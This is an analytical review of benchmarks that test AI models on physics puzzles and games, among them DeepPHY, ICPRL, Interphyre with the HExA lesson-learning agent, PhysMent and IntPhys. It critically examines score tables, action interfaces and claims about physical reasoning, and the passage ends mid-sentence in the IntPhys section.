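There is a little evidence that Phy-Q scores predict how well a program plays outside the test. Xue and colleagues ran the four hand-written programs on levels from the 2021 AIBIRDS competition. Bambirds passed 27%, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20% each, and Pig Shooter none. With the tie broken by game points, the programs rank in the same order as they do by Phy-Q score. Plain pass rates on new templates would have put Bambirds third. Four programs are too few to establish much, and no learning agent was tested.

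Forecasts about Angry Birds have been unreliable too. Xue and colleagues recall a 2016 prediction that AI would outperform people at the game within about four years, but when they wrote, they thought this very unlikely. They tested small networks with little training, so their results can't be used to predict how a current model would do.

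## DeepPHY: vision-language models playing six physics games

The programs tested on Phy-Q had either practised Angry Birds or followed rules that people wrote for it. A general vision-language model can attempt the game without such practice or rules. *DeepPHY*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests these models zero-shot on six physics games. It compares 16 models, the newest from June 2025, with a program that acts at random. The best models beat random play in every game, though sometimes narrowly, and usually did much worse than people. It is less clear how much of the gap with people is due to a poor grasp of physics.

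### The six games

DeepPHY uses 1,000 of PHYRE's one-ball puzzles. The distinction between familiar and new templates doesn't apply to a model that wasn't trained on PHYRE, because every template is new to it.

In I-PHYRE, the player has to make every red ball fall into the abyss below the platforms and can only do so by removing grey blocks. Black blocks stay in place, blue ones fall and slide, and springs or rigid sticks connect some of the objects. The scene keeps moving between removals, so removing the same block a second later can have a different effect.

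In one I-PHYRE puzzle, two red balls rest on a loose beam with grey blocks under both ends. A long ledge lies below, with a gap beyond its right-hand end. Removing the upper right block first tips the beam to the right, and the balls should roll off towards the gap. Removing the upper left block first makes them roll left and land on the ledge. Removing both at once drops the beam level, and the balls may stay on it. A fast ball could also cross the gap and land on a second ledge on the far side.

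In Kinetix, the player controls a machine made of jointed shapes, with up to four motors and two thrusters. A green part has to touch a blue one without touching anything red. The 74 test levels range from a simple push to making a robot walk, which requires coordinating several motors.

Pooltool is a realistic billiards simulator. The player has to sink the nine-ball but must always aim first at the lowest-numbered ball on the table, so it helps to plan where the white cue ball will stop.

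DeepPHY uses 34 levels of the commercial Angry Birds game, whereas Phy-Q uses a research copy. The player has to predict a bird's flight path and find the block whose removal will make a structure collapse.

In Cut the Rope, another commercial game, a piece of candy hangs from ropes, and the player has to get it to a small monster by cutting ropes, popping bubbles and squeezing air cushions. Success often depends on cutting a rope at the right point in the candy's swing. The test uses 88 levels.

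### Turning a game into questions

The designers found that models are unreliable at writing exact coordinates or forces, so they replaced most continuous choices with short menus.

| Game | What the model chooses | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | One of 25 grid cells and one of 5 ball sizes | 10 attempts |
| I-PHYRE | A list of numbered blocks, with a removal time for each | 10 attempts |
| Kinetix | Forward, reverse or off for each motor; on or off for each thruster | 16 moves |
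| Pooltool | One of 3 speeds and one of 9 points on the cue ball | 15 shots |
| Angry Birds | An angle from 0 to 90 degrees and a power from 0 to 1 | The birds supplied |
| Cut the Rope | One command at a time, such as cutting a numbered rope or waiting | 10 moves |

DeepPHY also alters most of the pictures. A PHYRE prompt contains the plain scene and a copy with the grid drawn over it. In I-PHYRE, Kinetix and Cut the Rope, numbers mark the objects the model can control. Pooltool appears as a flat view from above.

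In PHYRE and I-PHYRE, the model must submit a complete plan before anything moves. If the plan fails, the next prompt includes the failed action, a picture of what happened and, in PHYRE, an instruction not to repeat that action. In the other four games, the model acts, sees the new state and acts again.

Some of these changes remove part of the game. Pooltool's interface always aims the cue at the lowest-numbered ball, so the model never chooses a direction. Kinetix normally allows a decision at each of up to 256 steps, but successive pictures would look almost identical, so DeepPHY makes each command last 16 steps.

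DeepPHY uses two kinds of prompt. With the direct prompt, the model only has to give an action, while with the other it also has to predict what the action will do.

### Scores by game

The table gives the percentage of puzzles or games won with the direct prompt, from *DeepPHY*, with each model's release date.

| Player | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | Kinetix | Pooltool | Angry Birds | Cut the Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
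| Random play | 7.6 | 62.5 | 21.4 | 48.0 | 17.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B (January 2025) | 10.1 | 45.0 | 14.9 | 18.0 | 29.4 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 15.6 | 66.7 | 15.1 | 72.5 | 41.2 | 20.5 |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 23.1 | 81.7 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 7.2 | 71.7 | 23.2 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 16.4 | 58.3 | 24.1 | 68.0 | 35.3 | 22.7 |
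| People | – | – | – | 100 | 64.7 | 41.4 |

In PHYRE, o3 solved only 2.9% of the puzzles on its first attempt, and it doesn't seem to have learned much from its failures. On its second attempt it solved 4.1% of the puzzles still unsolved, and on its tenth it solved 1.9%. Some decline is natural because the easier puzzles are solved first, but a player that was working out each scene should offset part of it. o3's results come to about 10 on the ten-attempt version of AUCCESS, compared with 36.6 for the people Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested. However, those people could place the ball anywhere, while o3 was limited to the grid.

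The I-PHYRE scores look much better, and DeepPHY presents them as evidence of "effective temporal planning and causal reasoning". But random play also scored well, solving 62.5% of the puzzles within ten attempts, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Over three runs, random play solved 33 of the 40 puzzles at least once and o3 solved 35. The first-attempt results are better evidence of planning, since o3 solved 39% of the puzzles and random play solved 20.5%.

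In Kinetix, even the best models scored only a few points above random play. The designers report that number labels helped on small levels and often hurt on larger ones, but these differences may be noise. The random player can't see labels, yet on the 24 medium levels it scored 31% in the runs without them and 40% in the runs with them. Most models' scores differed by less than that between runs with and without labels.

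The billiards scores are the least informative. GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) won all 100 games by choosing medium speed and top spin for every shot. The game is deterministic and the interface does the aiming, so the same shots produced the same win every time. The designers call this score misleading. They also criticize the models for always hitting the ball straight at the target, which is less fair because the models could not choose the direction.

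People clearly outperformed the models in Angry Birds and Cut the Rope, but the human samples are tiny. The human scores for Angry Birds and billiards came from two of the researchers, neither an expert player, and those for Cut the Rope came from five paid online workers. The designers offer these figures only as a rough guide.

### A failed episode in Kinetix

In one Kinetix episode, Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) was given the prompt that asks for a prediction. It correctly predicted that its first move would send its machine up and to the right, and the machine came closer to the target. The model then repeated the command, but the machine was already moving, so the second push sent it straight into an obstacle.

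The first move went as predicted, so the model had probably read the scene correctly. Its command was also in a valid format. The error was in the second prediction, which treated a moving object as if it were at rest. This mistake was easier to make because a still picture doesn't show speed, so the model had to infer it by comparing the scene before and after the first move. It was also harder to correct because each command lasts for 16 steps, which left no chance to brake halfway.

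In another episode, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) controlled a robot arm. On its first, fifth and twelfth moves, it predicted that the arm would swing or extend towards the green object. It gave the same command on the first and fifth moves and changed only one number on the twelfth, even though the prompt listed the distances that earlier moves had produced. The action format may partly explain this. The prompt offers "positive" and "negative" rotation without defining which is clockwise, so the model had to find out by watching the arm. The model also set the fifth number in its command to 2. Kinetix has at most four motors, so that number should control a thruster, and thrusters accept only 0 or 1.

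### Can models describe physics but not control it?

DeepPHY concludes that the models' understanding of physics is largely descriptive. They can say what should happen but can't turn this into a precise action. As evidence, the paper cites sensible predictions followed by failed moves, and it reports that asking for a prediction rarely improved the score.

Sensible predictions are weak evidence of understanding. For example, "The arm will extend towards the green object" describes what the player wants and would fit almost any command that worked. To test whether a model can foresee an action's effect, a researcher would have to choose the action and ask the model where every object will end up.

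The effect of asking for a prediction also varied widely. In PHYRE, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 2.5% to 12.9% and lowered o3's from 23.1% to 21.4%. In I-PHYRE, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nine points and Claude Opus 4 lost twenty. Sonnet 4's knowledge of physics was the same under both PHYRE prompts, so the difference between its scores must come from something else, such as how it handled the answer format.

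**Coarse actions.** A PHYRE solution need only tolerate a shift of half a pixel, but the centres of neighbouring cells in DeepPHY are about 51 pixels apart, so the grid may have no working placement at all for some puzzles. The random player's results suggest that this is common. It succeeded on 1.12% of first attempts, which means that on average between one and two of the 125 possible placements work. If every puzzle had the same chance, fifty random attempts would solve

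$$1 - (1 - 0.0112)^{50} \approx 43\%$$

of them. In five runs of ten attempts, random play solved only 22.7%. The working placements must therefore be concentrated in a minority of the puzzles, and many others probably have very few or none. Checking all 125 placements on every puzzle would show how high a perfect player could score.

A later experiment used a finer grid, with 64 cells and 8 sizes, and most of the same models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 16.4% to 22.1%, and o3's from 23.1% to 30.8%. But random play improved by about the same proportion, from 7.6% to 10.8%, and the set of test puzzles was different. The higher scores therefore aren't evidence that the models could already identify the right position for the ball but couldn't specify it on the coarse grid.

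Models still seem to have trouble seeing the level in Cut the Rope, although the designers argue that their labels shift the difficulty from seeing to reasoning. In the designers' own example, two models were shown a level in which two of the four ropes cross. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three ropes and gave the right answer only after a hint that ropes run between pins and candy. OpenAI's o3 counted four but attached the upper two to the wrong things, and the hint didn't help. The labels in this game mark the pins that hold the ropes, but the model still has to see where each rope leads. A model that misreads this will cut the wrong rope even if it understands how objects swing.

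Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, also tested five models on The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s puzzle game about chain reactions that the models had to play with a mouse instead of menus. None of the five solved a complete puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini (August 2025) scored 78% and 75% on questions about the properties and states of objects. They completed only 6% and 8% of the manipulation tasks, such as moving a named object to a named place, because their coordinates were too imprecise. These tasks require no physics. UI-TARS 1.5, a small model trained to operate computer screens, clicked more accurately but planned badly.

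Part of the gap between describing and acting therefore comes from the models' difficulty in pointing to locations. DeepPHY's menus mostly remove that difficulty, but they also rule out precise solutions. The designers' explanation fits the Kinetix collision well, but the PHYRE and Cut the Rope scores reflect both errors about physics and the effects of the grid, the pictures and the prompt.

### ICPRL: training a model by letting it play

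In March 2026, several of the same researchers published *ICPRL*, a study of whether training can close the gap. They trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on only PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then tested them on the other four games without further training.

The system has two parts. The first, the policy model, looks at the scene and the record of failed attempts and proposes an action. It began by imitating successful games played by larger models, many of which had needed five to ten attempts. Then it played for itself, using a form of reinforcement learning that compares several runs at the same puzzle. For attempt $k$ in run $i$, the training signal is

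$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_{i,k} - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

where $R_{i,k}$ is the reward that eventually followed, reduced by 5% for each attempt in between, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the runs. Suppose the model plays a puzzle four times and succeeds only once, on the third attempt. The first attempt of that run has a reward of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, and the first attempts of the other three runs have 0. The signal is then about +1.7 for the successful run and -0.6 for each of the others. Training makes the actions in the successful run more likely, including the early failures that led up to the solution.

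The second part, the world model, estimates the probability that an action will succeed. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of working and failing actions, with written descriptions based on five frames of what followed. During play, the policy model proposes up to 32 actions, the world model scores them, and a short search picks the best. In PHYRE, the score also depends on whether similar placements would work:

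$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times p_{\text{action}} + 0.25 \times p_{\text{neighbours}}$$

A placement with an estimated 90% chance whose neighbours average 10% scores 0.70. One with an estimated 80% chance whose neighbours average 70% scores 0.775, so the system ranks it higher.

The table shows results for the larger version, which has seven billion parameters. The researchers retested the other players on the same puzzles, so some scores differ from those in DeepPHY.

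| Game | Random play | Qwen 7B before training | Policy model alone | Full system | OpenAI o3 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE (trained) | 10.8 | 10.1 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 30.8 |
| I-PHYRE (trained) | 53.3 | 32.4 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 26.9 |
| Pooltool | 48.0 | 26.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 25.7 |
| Angry Birds | 17.6 | 20.6 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

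The gains on the two training games are large. On the same PHYRE puzzles, with the same grid of 512 placements to choose from, the trained system's success rate was 15 points higher than o3's. So o3 missed many puzzles that could be solved with those placements, and the grid can't account for all of its failures.

Adding the world model raised the policy model's scores by only two or three points in the training games. When the researchers had a general model with no extra training judge its own proposals in the same way, scores fell, with Gemini 2.5 Pro dropping from 22.1% to 12.3% in PHYRE. This resembles the earlier results with specialised PHYRE agents, which did no better with poor forecasts than without forecasts.

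Transfer to the unseen games was uneven. In Angry Birds, the full system won 16 of the 34 levels, compared with 7 for the untrained model and 14 for the best model in DeepPHY. In Cut the Rope, it improved but stayed below Claude Opus 4's 26.1%. In Kinetix, it remained slightly worse than random play, which the researchers attribute to the fine control of separate parts that the game requires. In billiards, it scored 71%, below the 75% that Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) had scored in DeepPHY without special training. The researchers highlight that 71% is more than double o3's score, but o3 was far below random play in that game.

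The researchers describe the gains in unseen games as "genuine in-context acquisition of the environment's physical dynamics". The model may instead have learned a more general strategy of trying something different after a failure. In billiards, the untrained model won 23.5% of its games with the first shot and another 3% with the next fourteen. A player that varied its shots at random would win 48%, so variety alone could account for about half of the improvement.

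An experiment on the training data supports this reading. The researchers trained one copy of the model to imitate games won on the first attempt and another to imitate games with several failures before the win. In PHYRE, the first copy solved 13% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 29% within ten, while the second solved 4% on the first attempt and 36% within ten. In I-PHYRE, the first copy solved 36% on the first attempt and no more in the next nine. Training on games with failures evidently teaches a model to recover from them, which helps in any puzzle game that allows repeated attempts. This skill needn't involve new knowledge of how objects move, though it is harder to explain the gains in Angry Birds this way, because a missed shot there uses up a bird.

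### Models released later in 2026

No general model released since mid-2025 appears to have a published DeepPHY score, so the figures above describe systems more than a year old. The closest recent evidence comes from simulated robots. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 systems on 60 household tasks, such as finding a hidden object or stacking boxes. The general models chose each movement and its size, and ordinary control software carried it out. Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) did best, completing 13 of the 60 tasks.

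After each task, the general models also answered questions about the scene and what had happened in it. They answered every question correctly in 347 of 480 episodes, but in 71.8% of those they had made no measurable progress on the task. This is limited evidence of a gap between describing and acting. Across all 480 episodes, the share with no progress was 76.3%, so a model that answered correctly was only slightly more likely to have made progress. The questions were also mostly about what was in the scene and what had changed, and rarely tested whether a model could predict the effect of an action.

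Seven of the tasks focused on physical reasoning, and only one system completed any of them. GPT-6.1-Sol, another of the models tested in November 2026, built a stable tower from a board and two boxes. It then gave the wrong answer when asked which stacking order would be most stable, and it failed to build the tower in a second run.

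## Interphyre: language-model agents that can run experiments

The models in *DeepPHY* played from pictures, and every action they tried counted as a move. Interphyre gives a model exact positions as text and lets it test placements in the simulator before making a move. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) built it from PHYRE's level designs for *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*. With the simulator and a list of lessons from earlier puzzles, models that had solved almost none of the hardest puzzles solved most of them. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from physical reasoning and how much from efficient search.

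### What the agent receives

Interphyre has 25 hand-made levels, each a task template with 10,000 variants. The rules are much the same as in PHYRE's one-ball puzzles. A program searched a grid of placements to confirm that every variant has a solution. Chandra and colleagues say that PHYRE's check failed to exclude some unsolvable puzzles. That seems doubtful, because Bakhtin and colleagues accepted a puzzle only if random placements had solved it.

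The agent reads a description of the puzzle and then works with a set of tools.

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Level state | Each object's position, size and angle, whether it can move, and the goal |
| Full simulation | Success or failure, and where everything comes to rest |
| Partial simulation | Positions and velocities at a chosen moment |
| Contact log | Which objects touched in the last simulation, and when |
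| Level analysis | Measurements for one level, such as the width of a gap |
| Finish | The result of a final placement |

The Catapult level has four tools of its own. One lists the scene's geometry, one reports what the red ball will hit first, one traces the green ball's path, and one follows any objects the agent names.

The agent has 25 turns per puzzle. In each turn, it writes down its reasoning, calls one tool and reads the result. A successful full simulation wins the puzzle, so the agent never has to commit to an untested placement. It can run about 24 full simulations. If the red ball would overlap another object, the tool reports how far to move it, but the call still uses up a turn.

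Chandra and colleagues say that their instructions contain no hints about strategy or direction. However, several of the tools give a recommended direction to push, and the instructions for the level Pass the Parcel mention that a ramp is useful for rolling the red ball onto a basket.

### One placement without tools

In the zero-shot test, the model has no tools. It receives the list of objects, writes two or three short sentences explaining its choice, and gives one placement. The table shows the percentage of variants solved by random placement, by gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) and by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

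| Level | What has to happen | Random | gpt-oss-120b | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to Earth | A ball leaves a platform and reaches the floor | 8 | 34.7 | 68 |
| Falling Into Place | A ball meets a falling jar | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Basket Case | A falling ball misses the basket below it | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| Two Body Problem | Two falling balls meet | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Tipping Point | An upright bar tips against a wall | 3 | 2 | 0 |
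| Cliffhanger | An upright bar falls off a platform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass the Parcel | A ball trapped under one basket drops into another | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catapult | A lever throws a ball into a basket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet's 68% on Down to Earth is far above chance. The player there only has to knock a ball off the correct side of a platform, and where it goes next hardly matters. In Catapult, the red ball has to hit a lever hard enough, and at the right point, to land the green ball in a basket on the other side of the scene. Every player did equally badly on the three lowest levels in the table, but Chandra and colleagues treat only Catapult and Pass the Parcel as the hardest and study those two in most detail.

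A model that scores zero may still have some idea how a catapult works, because a shot that bounces off the basket's rim counts the same as one that never reaches the lever. The short answer format also leaves little room for calculation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved none of 50 Catapult variants, even when the researchers set it to reason at length. But it used only 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in total, or fewer than 6,000 per puzzle on average, and on 13 puzzles it ran out of tokens before answering. It might have done better with a higher token limit.

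### Adding the simulator and a list of lessons

With the tools, Sonnet solved 11% of the Catapult variants and 20% of the Pass the Parcel variants. It still started each puzzle without anything it had learned from earlier ones. Chandra and colleagues designed their method, HExA, to keep that knowledge.

HExA first has the model practise on 56 variants of a level. Five of these supply the first list of lessons. The model then plays the others three at a time, and a language model compares the successes with the failures and revises the list. Some lessons describe a strategy and when to use it, and others describe a common mistake and how to correct it. All the learning is in the list, and the model's weights never change.

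Each strategy has a score that depends on how the games behind it went. A win within three turns earns a reward of 1, a win in four to seven turns earns 0.75, and a failure after ten or more turns earns -0.5. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, the strategy's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{r} + 1}{2}$$

with a minimum of 0.1. A strategy based on one game of each of these three kinds has an average reward of 0.42 and a score of 0.71. The highest-scoring strategies go into the model's instructions for later puzzles. For the final test, the researchers freeze the list and give the model 50 new variants of the same level.

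The table shows the percentage solved, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Model and help | Catapult | Pass the Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, tools | 11 (23.1) | 20 (18.7) |
| Sonnet 4.6, tools and records of past games | 62.9 (12.8) | 60 (15.0) |
| Sonnet 4.6, tools and HExA | 82.7 (12.5) | 96 (5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, tools | 92 (14.9) | 56 (17.6) |
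| GPT-6 Astra, tools and HExA | 100 (6.3) | 76 (11.4) |

One sentence in the paper lists Astra's scores without tools in the opposite order from its scores with HExA, so a reader could mistake 6% for the Catapult score. The level-by-level results in the appendix show that 6% is the score for Pass the Parcel.

Practice accounts for much of Sonnet's gain. An agent given two records of past games in its instructions, one successful and one failed where possible, solved about 60% of both levels. Turning the records into general lessons added another 20 percentage points on Catapult and 36 on Pass the Parcel. The lessons also have to suit the level. On Two Body Problem, the small model Qwen2.5 7B solved 50% with the right list of lessons, 12% with no list, and 9% with a list whose strategies came from another level.

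Astra needed the lessons much less. On Catapult, the tools alone took it from 0% to 92%, and the lessons mainly halved the number of turns. With lessons, though, it did worse than Sonnet on Pass the Parcel. The two models used separately built lists of lessons, so Sonnet's may have been better.

All the HExA scores in the table are within-template results, since the agent had practised on the same level. In a cross-template test, Chandra and colleagues had a model write lessons for Catapult without any experience of that level, using a description of it and the lists for Down to Earth, Two Body Problem and Pass the Parcel. With the tools and these lessons, Sonnet solved 44% of the Catapult variants, compared with 11% without them.

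This is a large gain, but its source is uncertain. One of the new lessons is to strike the lever to the right of its pivot. The older lessons behind it are about hitting a ball from the side opposite its goal and don't mention levers, so the model that wrote the new list must have supplied that part from its general knowledge. A comparison with advice written from the description alone would show how much the experience on other levels contributed.

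### A catapult shot in three trials

Chandra and colleagues print the full record of one Catapult test puzzle. The green ball sits on the left end of a lever, and the blue target lies in a basket at a horizontal position of 3.50. Sonnet, using HExA, begins with a placement from its list, a very large red ball slightly right of the pivot at a height of -0.5. It checks that this ball will hit the lever first and then traces the green ball's path. In the next two trials, it changes only the red ball's height.

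| Height of red ball | Where the green ball stops | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 4.78 | 1.28 too far |
| 0 | -0.92 | 4.42 too short |
| -0.25 | 3.29 | 0.21 too short |

After two trials, the agent knows that one height sends the ball too far and the other not far enough. Raising the red ball by half a unit moved the landing point by 5.7 units. According to the agent's list, a change that large means the landing point may jump suddenly somewhere between the two heights, so the agent can't rely on a straight line drawn between the two results. The line would give a height of about -0.39, but it assumes that the landing point changes steadily with height.

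The agent therefore tries the midpoint. Halving doesn't depend on the slope. It needs only one height that overshoots and one that falls short, and after each trial the agent can keep the half that still has one of each. After $n$ halvings, an interval that was 0.5 wide has a width of

$$\frac{0.5}{2^n}$$

so six halvings reduce it to less than 0.01. Here one is enough. The third trial lands within the 0.8 units that the list allows, and the agent runs a full simulation and wins on its sixth turn.

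Halving can fail if the landing point jumps right over the target, because the search then closes in on the jump. One practice puzzle had such a jump between heights of 0.34 and 0.35. The agent tried the height that overshot and won anyway, apparently because the green ball touched the blue one on its way past.

The same record shows how little physics this search requires. In the second trial, the green ball rises quickly and then loses nearly all its sideways speed just below a fixed black ball. It almost certainly hit the black ball, which would explain the sudden change in landing point, but the agent makes no attempt to explain the change. It also writes that it should "increase y (reduce drop height)", although increasing y makes the drop higher, and the move still works because it follows the list.

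Without the list, Sonnet failed the same puzzle. It traced the green ball for seven placements, and each time the ball ended up further from the target than it started. None of its red balls had a radius above 1, whereas the successful one had a radius of 2. It then gave up on the lever and tried to knock the blue ball out of the basket until its turns ran out. The list had given the other agent a good place to start as well as a way to search.

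### Keeping the lessons and removing the feedback

Chandra and colleagues also tested whether the lessons help without experiments. They gave Sonnet its finished list of lessons for each level but took away all its tools. The scores are percentages from a single run on 50 variants per level.

| What Sonnet has besides the lessons | Catapult | Pass the Parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One immediate answer | 16 | 22 | 19 |
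| 25 turns to reason, then one answer | 42 | 48 | 45 |
| Up to 25 placements, told only pass or fail | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All the tools | 86 | 96 | 91 |

The researchers interpret the 19% and 45% as evidence that the lessons improve the model's physical reasoning. They argue that Sonnet can't be recalling old placements because every test variant has a new layout. But the Catapult list includes exact coordinates to try first, and these may work unchanged in some variants. If that default placement alone solves about 16% of the variants, reasoning isn't needed to explain the first row. The researchers could test this by submitting the placement unchanged for all 50 variants.

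The rise from 19% to 45% is better evidence, because the lessons are the same and only the time to think is different. Sonnet must be adjusting the placement to fit the scene. But part of that adjustment is geometry. The default red ball is so large that it overlaps another object in many variants, and a model can avoid this with a little arithmetic, without predicting how anything will move. It is also unclear whether the extra turns would have helped without the lessons, since the 0% result comes from a single short answer.

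Most surprisingly, Sonnet did about as well with only pass-or-fail feedback as with all the tools, needing an average of 8 placements on Catapult and 5 on Pass the Parcel. Once it had good lessons, it apparently gained little from seeing paths and collisions. The pass-or-fail condition is also close to PHYRE's original game. There was no run with pass-or-fail feedback and no lessons. Such a run would show how much of the 90% comes from just having 25 tries.

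### Prediction, experiment and search

Zero-shot play tests prediction, because the model has to work out what a placement will do before anything moves, without help from a simulator. PHYRE ruled out private use of the simulator to isolate this ability. A high zero-shot score on unfamiliar levels would be strong evidence of physical reasoning.

A low score is harder to interpret. Catapult requires a precise numerical forecast of several collisions. People can't make such forecasts reliably either, and in the Virtual Tools game they usually succeeded by adjusting after a miss. A test that allows only one attempt doesn't measure the ability to correct a miss, which is part of physical reasoning.

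Play with tools includes it. Choosing what to try, noticing that a result is unexpected and working out what to change are all ways of using knowledge to bring about an event. Having the simulator is clearly not enough to win, because Sonnet had it and still failed nine Catapult puzzles in ten. Nor could Astra have reached 92% by luck. Even if one random placement in a hundred worked, 25 blind guesses would solve only

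$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$$

of the puzzles, and random placement solved none in the zero-shot test.

The objection is that the simulator does the predicting. In the catapult example, the agent never had to foresee where the green ball would land, because the trace recorded it. The agent needed a reasonable starting point and a rule for narrowing the gap, and a short program could apply the same rule. Chandra and colleagues compare HExA with other language-model methods and with reinforcement learning, but not with an ordinary numerical search given the same starting placement and 25 turns. If such a search did nearly as well, the high scores would be weak evidence of physical reasoning.

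Interphyre's reinforcement-learning experiment gives some reason for caution about treating high scores as evidence of physical understanding. It trained Qwen2.5 3B, a very small model by current standards, on 50 variants of Down to Earth. The model solved 6% of new variants before training and all of them after five passes through the practice set. That is well above Sonnet's 68% without tools, but the small model had learned to play only one level, and few people would conclude that it understands falling objects better than Sonnet does.

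Success with tools shows that an agent can find a solution by experiment, while the zero-shot score measures how well it does without experimenting. For a robot that can rehearse its actions in an accurate simulator, the score with tools may be more useful. If the robot has to act immediately, or if its simulator is poor, the zero-shot score matters more.

Interphyre can also save a simulation halfway through and continue it in two versions that differ in one respect, which could test prediction without requiring exact coordinates. Chandra and colleagues show this with two successful Catapult shots. In the first, the green ball bounces off the fixed black ball into the basket, and in the second it flies straight in. Removing the black ball makes only the first shot fail, and shrinking the red ball makes only the second fail.

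A researcher could describe such a shot to a model and ask which change would ruin it. The answer depends on the path, so a general rule such as "the black ball matters" wouldn't help. Chandra and colleagues have so far looked for this knowledge in a model's internal activity rather than in its answers. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of Qwen3 8B to predict the results of such changes. The classifiers beat chance on three levels, but only when the researchers accounted for which kind of solution each variant had. This suggests that the model represents something about cause and effect in these scenes, though it may not use that information when it chooses a placement.

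### Experiments to find something unknown

In Interphyre, the agent knows the goal and the simulator reports success. In other recent tests, the agent runs experiments to find an unknown law or quantity, so it has to draw a conclusion from what it observes.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places an agent in a simulated world with a hidden law of motion that differs from ordinary physics. In each round, the agent chooses the positions, velocities and charges of the test particles it releases, and requests measurements at particular times. To win, it must then submit a law that correctly predicts motion it hasn't seen. The score depends on how accurate those predictions are and how well the agent's explanation matches one written by people.

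Chandra and colleagues tried HExA there with the newer Claude Sonnet 5. In two of the three worlds they used, the agent had practised under the same hidden law, so its lessons could contain the answer. In the third world, which was new to it, the agent averaged 1.3 passes in 15 sessions by the strictest standard without lessons, and 6.7 with lessons from other worlds. This is better evidence that an agent can learn how to experiment, rather than just the solution to one kind of puzzle.

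*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary physical laws, but the agent has to measure quantities that a textbook problem would supply. It has 105 problems and 26 tools for pushing objects, reading their speeds and changing the scene. In one problem, it has to tell which of several spheres is hollow from how they roll. In another, it has to find the steepest slope on which an object stays put, which calls for the same kind of halving search as the catapult shot. The simulator doesn't indicate when the agent has found the answer, so the agent has to decide when it has measured enough.

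Seven models scored between 25% and 67% overall. Most scored below 30% on problems that involve one physical idea but require a long experiment, and harder physics didn't consistently lower their scores. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to answering too soon, exploring inefficiently and losing track of simulation results, rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge of physics.

Models have even more trouble when they have to decide what to investigate. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), twelve language models could handle objects and build tools in worlds with altered physical laws. They were given no task and no hint that anything was unusual, and only one made any discoveries.

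## IntPhys: telling possible videos from impossible ones

The IntPhys benchmark tests a system's expectations without requiring it to act. The system watches short films made with Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and scores how plausible each one is. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, took the idea from violation-of-expectation studies with infants. They compare the benchmark to unit testing in software, which checks one component in isolation. A system could pass and still be unable to use its knowledge to plan or answer questions.

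In 2025 a version of V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. Its developers concluded that it had learned intuitive physics from ordinary videos. Later experiments cast doubt on what the model's "surprise" measures, though not on the score itself.

### Films in sets of four

IntPhys has three blocks of films, each testing one principle. Object permanence means that objects don't pop in and out of existence. Shape constancy means that rigid objects keep their shape. Spatio-temporal continuity means that objects move along unbroken paths.

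The films come in sets of four. In one object-permanence set, each film begins with one or two objects. A screen rises and hides them, then drops to show one or two objects. Two of the films are possible (1→1 and 2→2) and two are impossible (1→2 and 2→1). The designers can join any beginning to any ending while the screen is up, so the two possible films together contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones.

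This matching removes many shortcuts. A system gains nothing by reacting to an odd shadow, because any frame in an impossible film also appears in a possible one. Nor does it help to find some beginnings or endings stranger than others. Suppose a system's surprise is just an amount $a$ for the beginning plus an amount $b$ for the ending. The totals for the possible and the impossible films are then

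$$(a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2) = (a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1)$$

and the system can't tell them apart. To beat chance, it has to relate the ending to the beginning.

The matching leaves cues in the changes between frames. In half the scenarios the violation happens in plain view, for example when an object vanishes, and a system that merely reacts to sudden changes could detect that. Violations behind the screen are a stricter test because the system has to keep track of what was there before.

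Each block also varies the number of objects from one to three and uses three kinds of motion, which makes 18 scenarios. The most complicated kind contains two violations that cancel out, such as an object disappearing and later returning, so comparing the first and last frames doesn't reveal them. The test set has 200 films of each scenario, or 3,600 per block, with random shapes, textures, paths and camera positions. The designers keep the answers private. They also supply 15,000 training films, all physically possible.

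### Two error rates

The relative error rate is the share of sets in which a system finds the possible films less plausible, in total, than the impossible ones. If $P$ is the plausibility score and $N$ is the number of sets,

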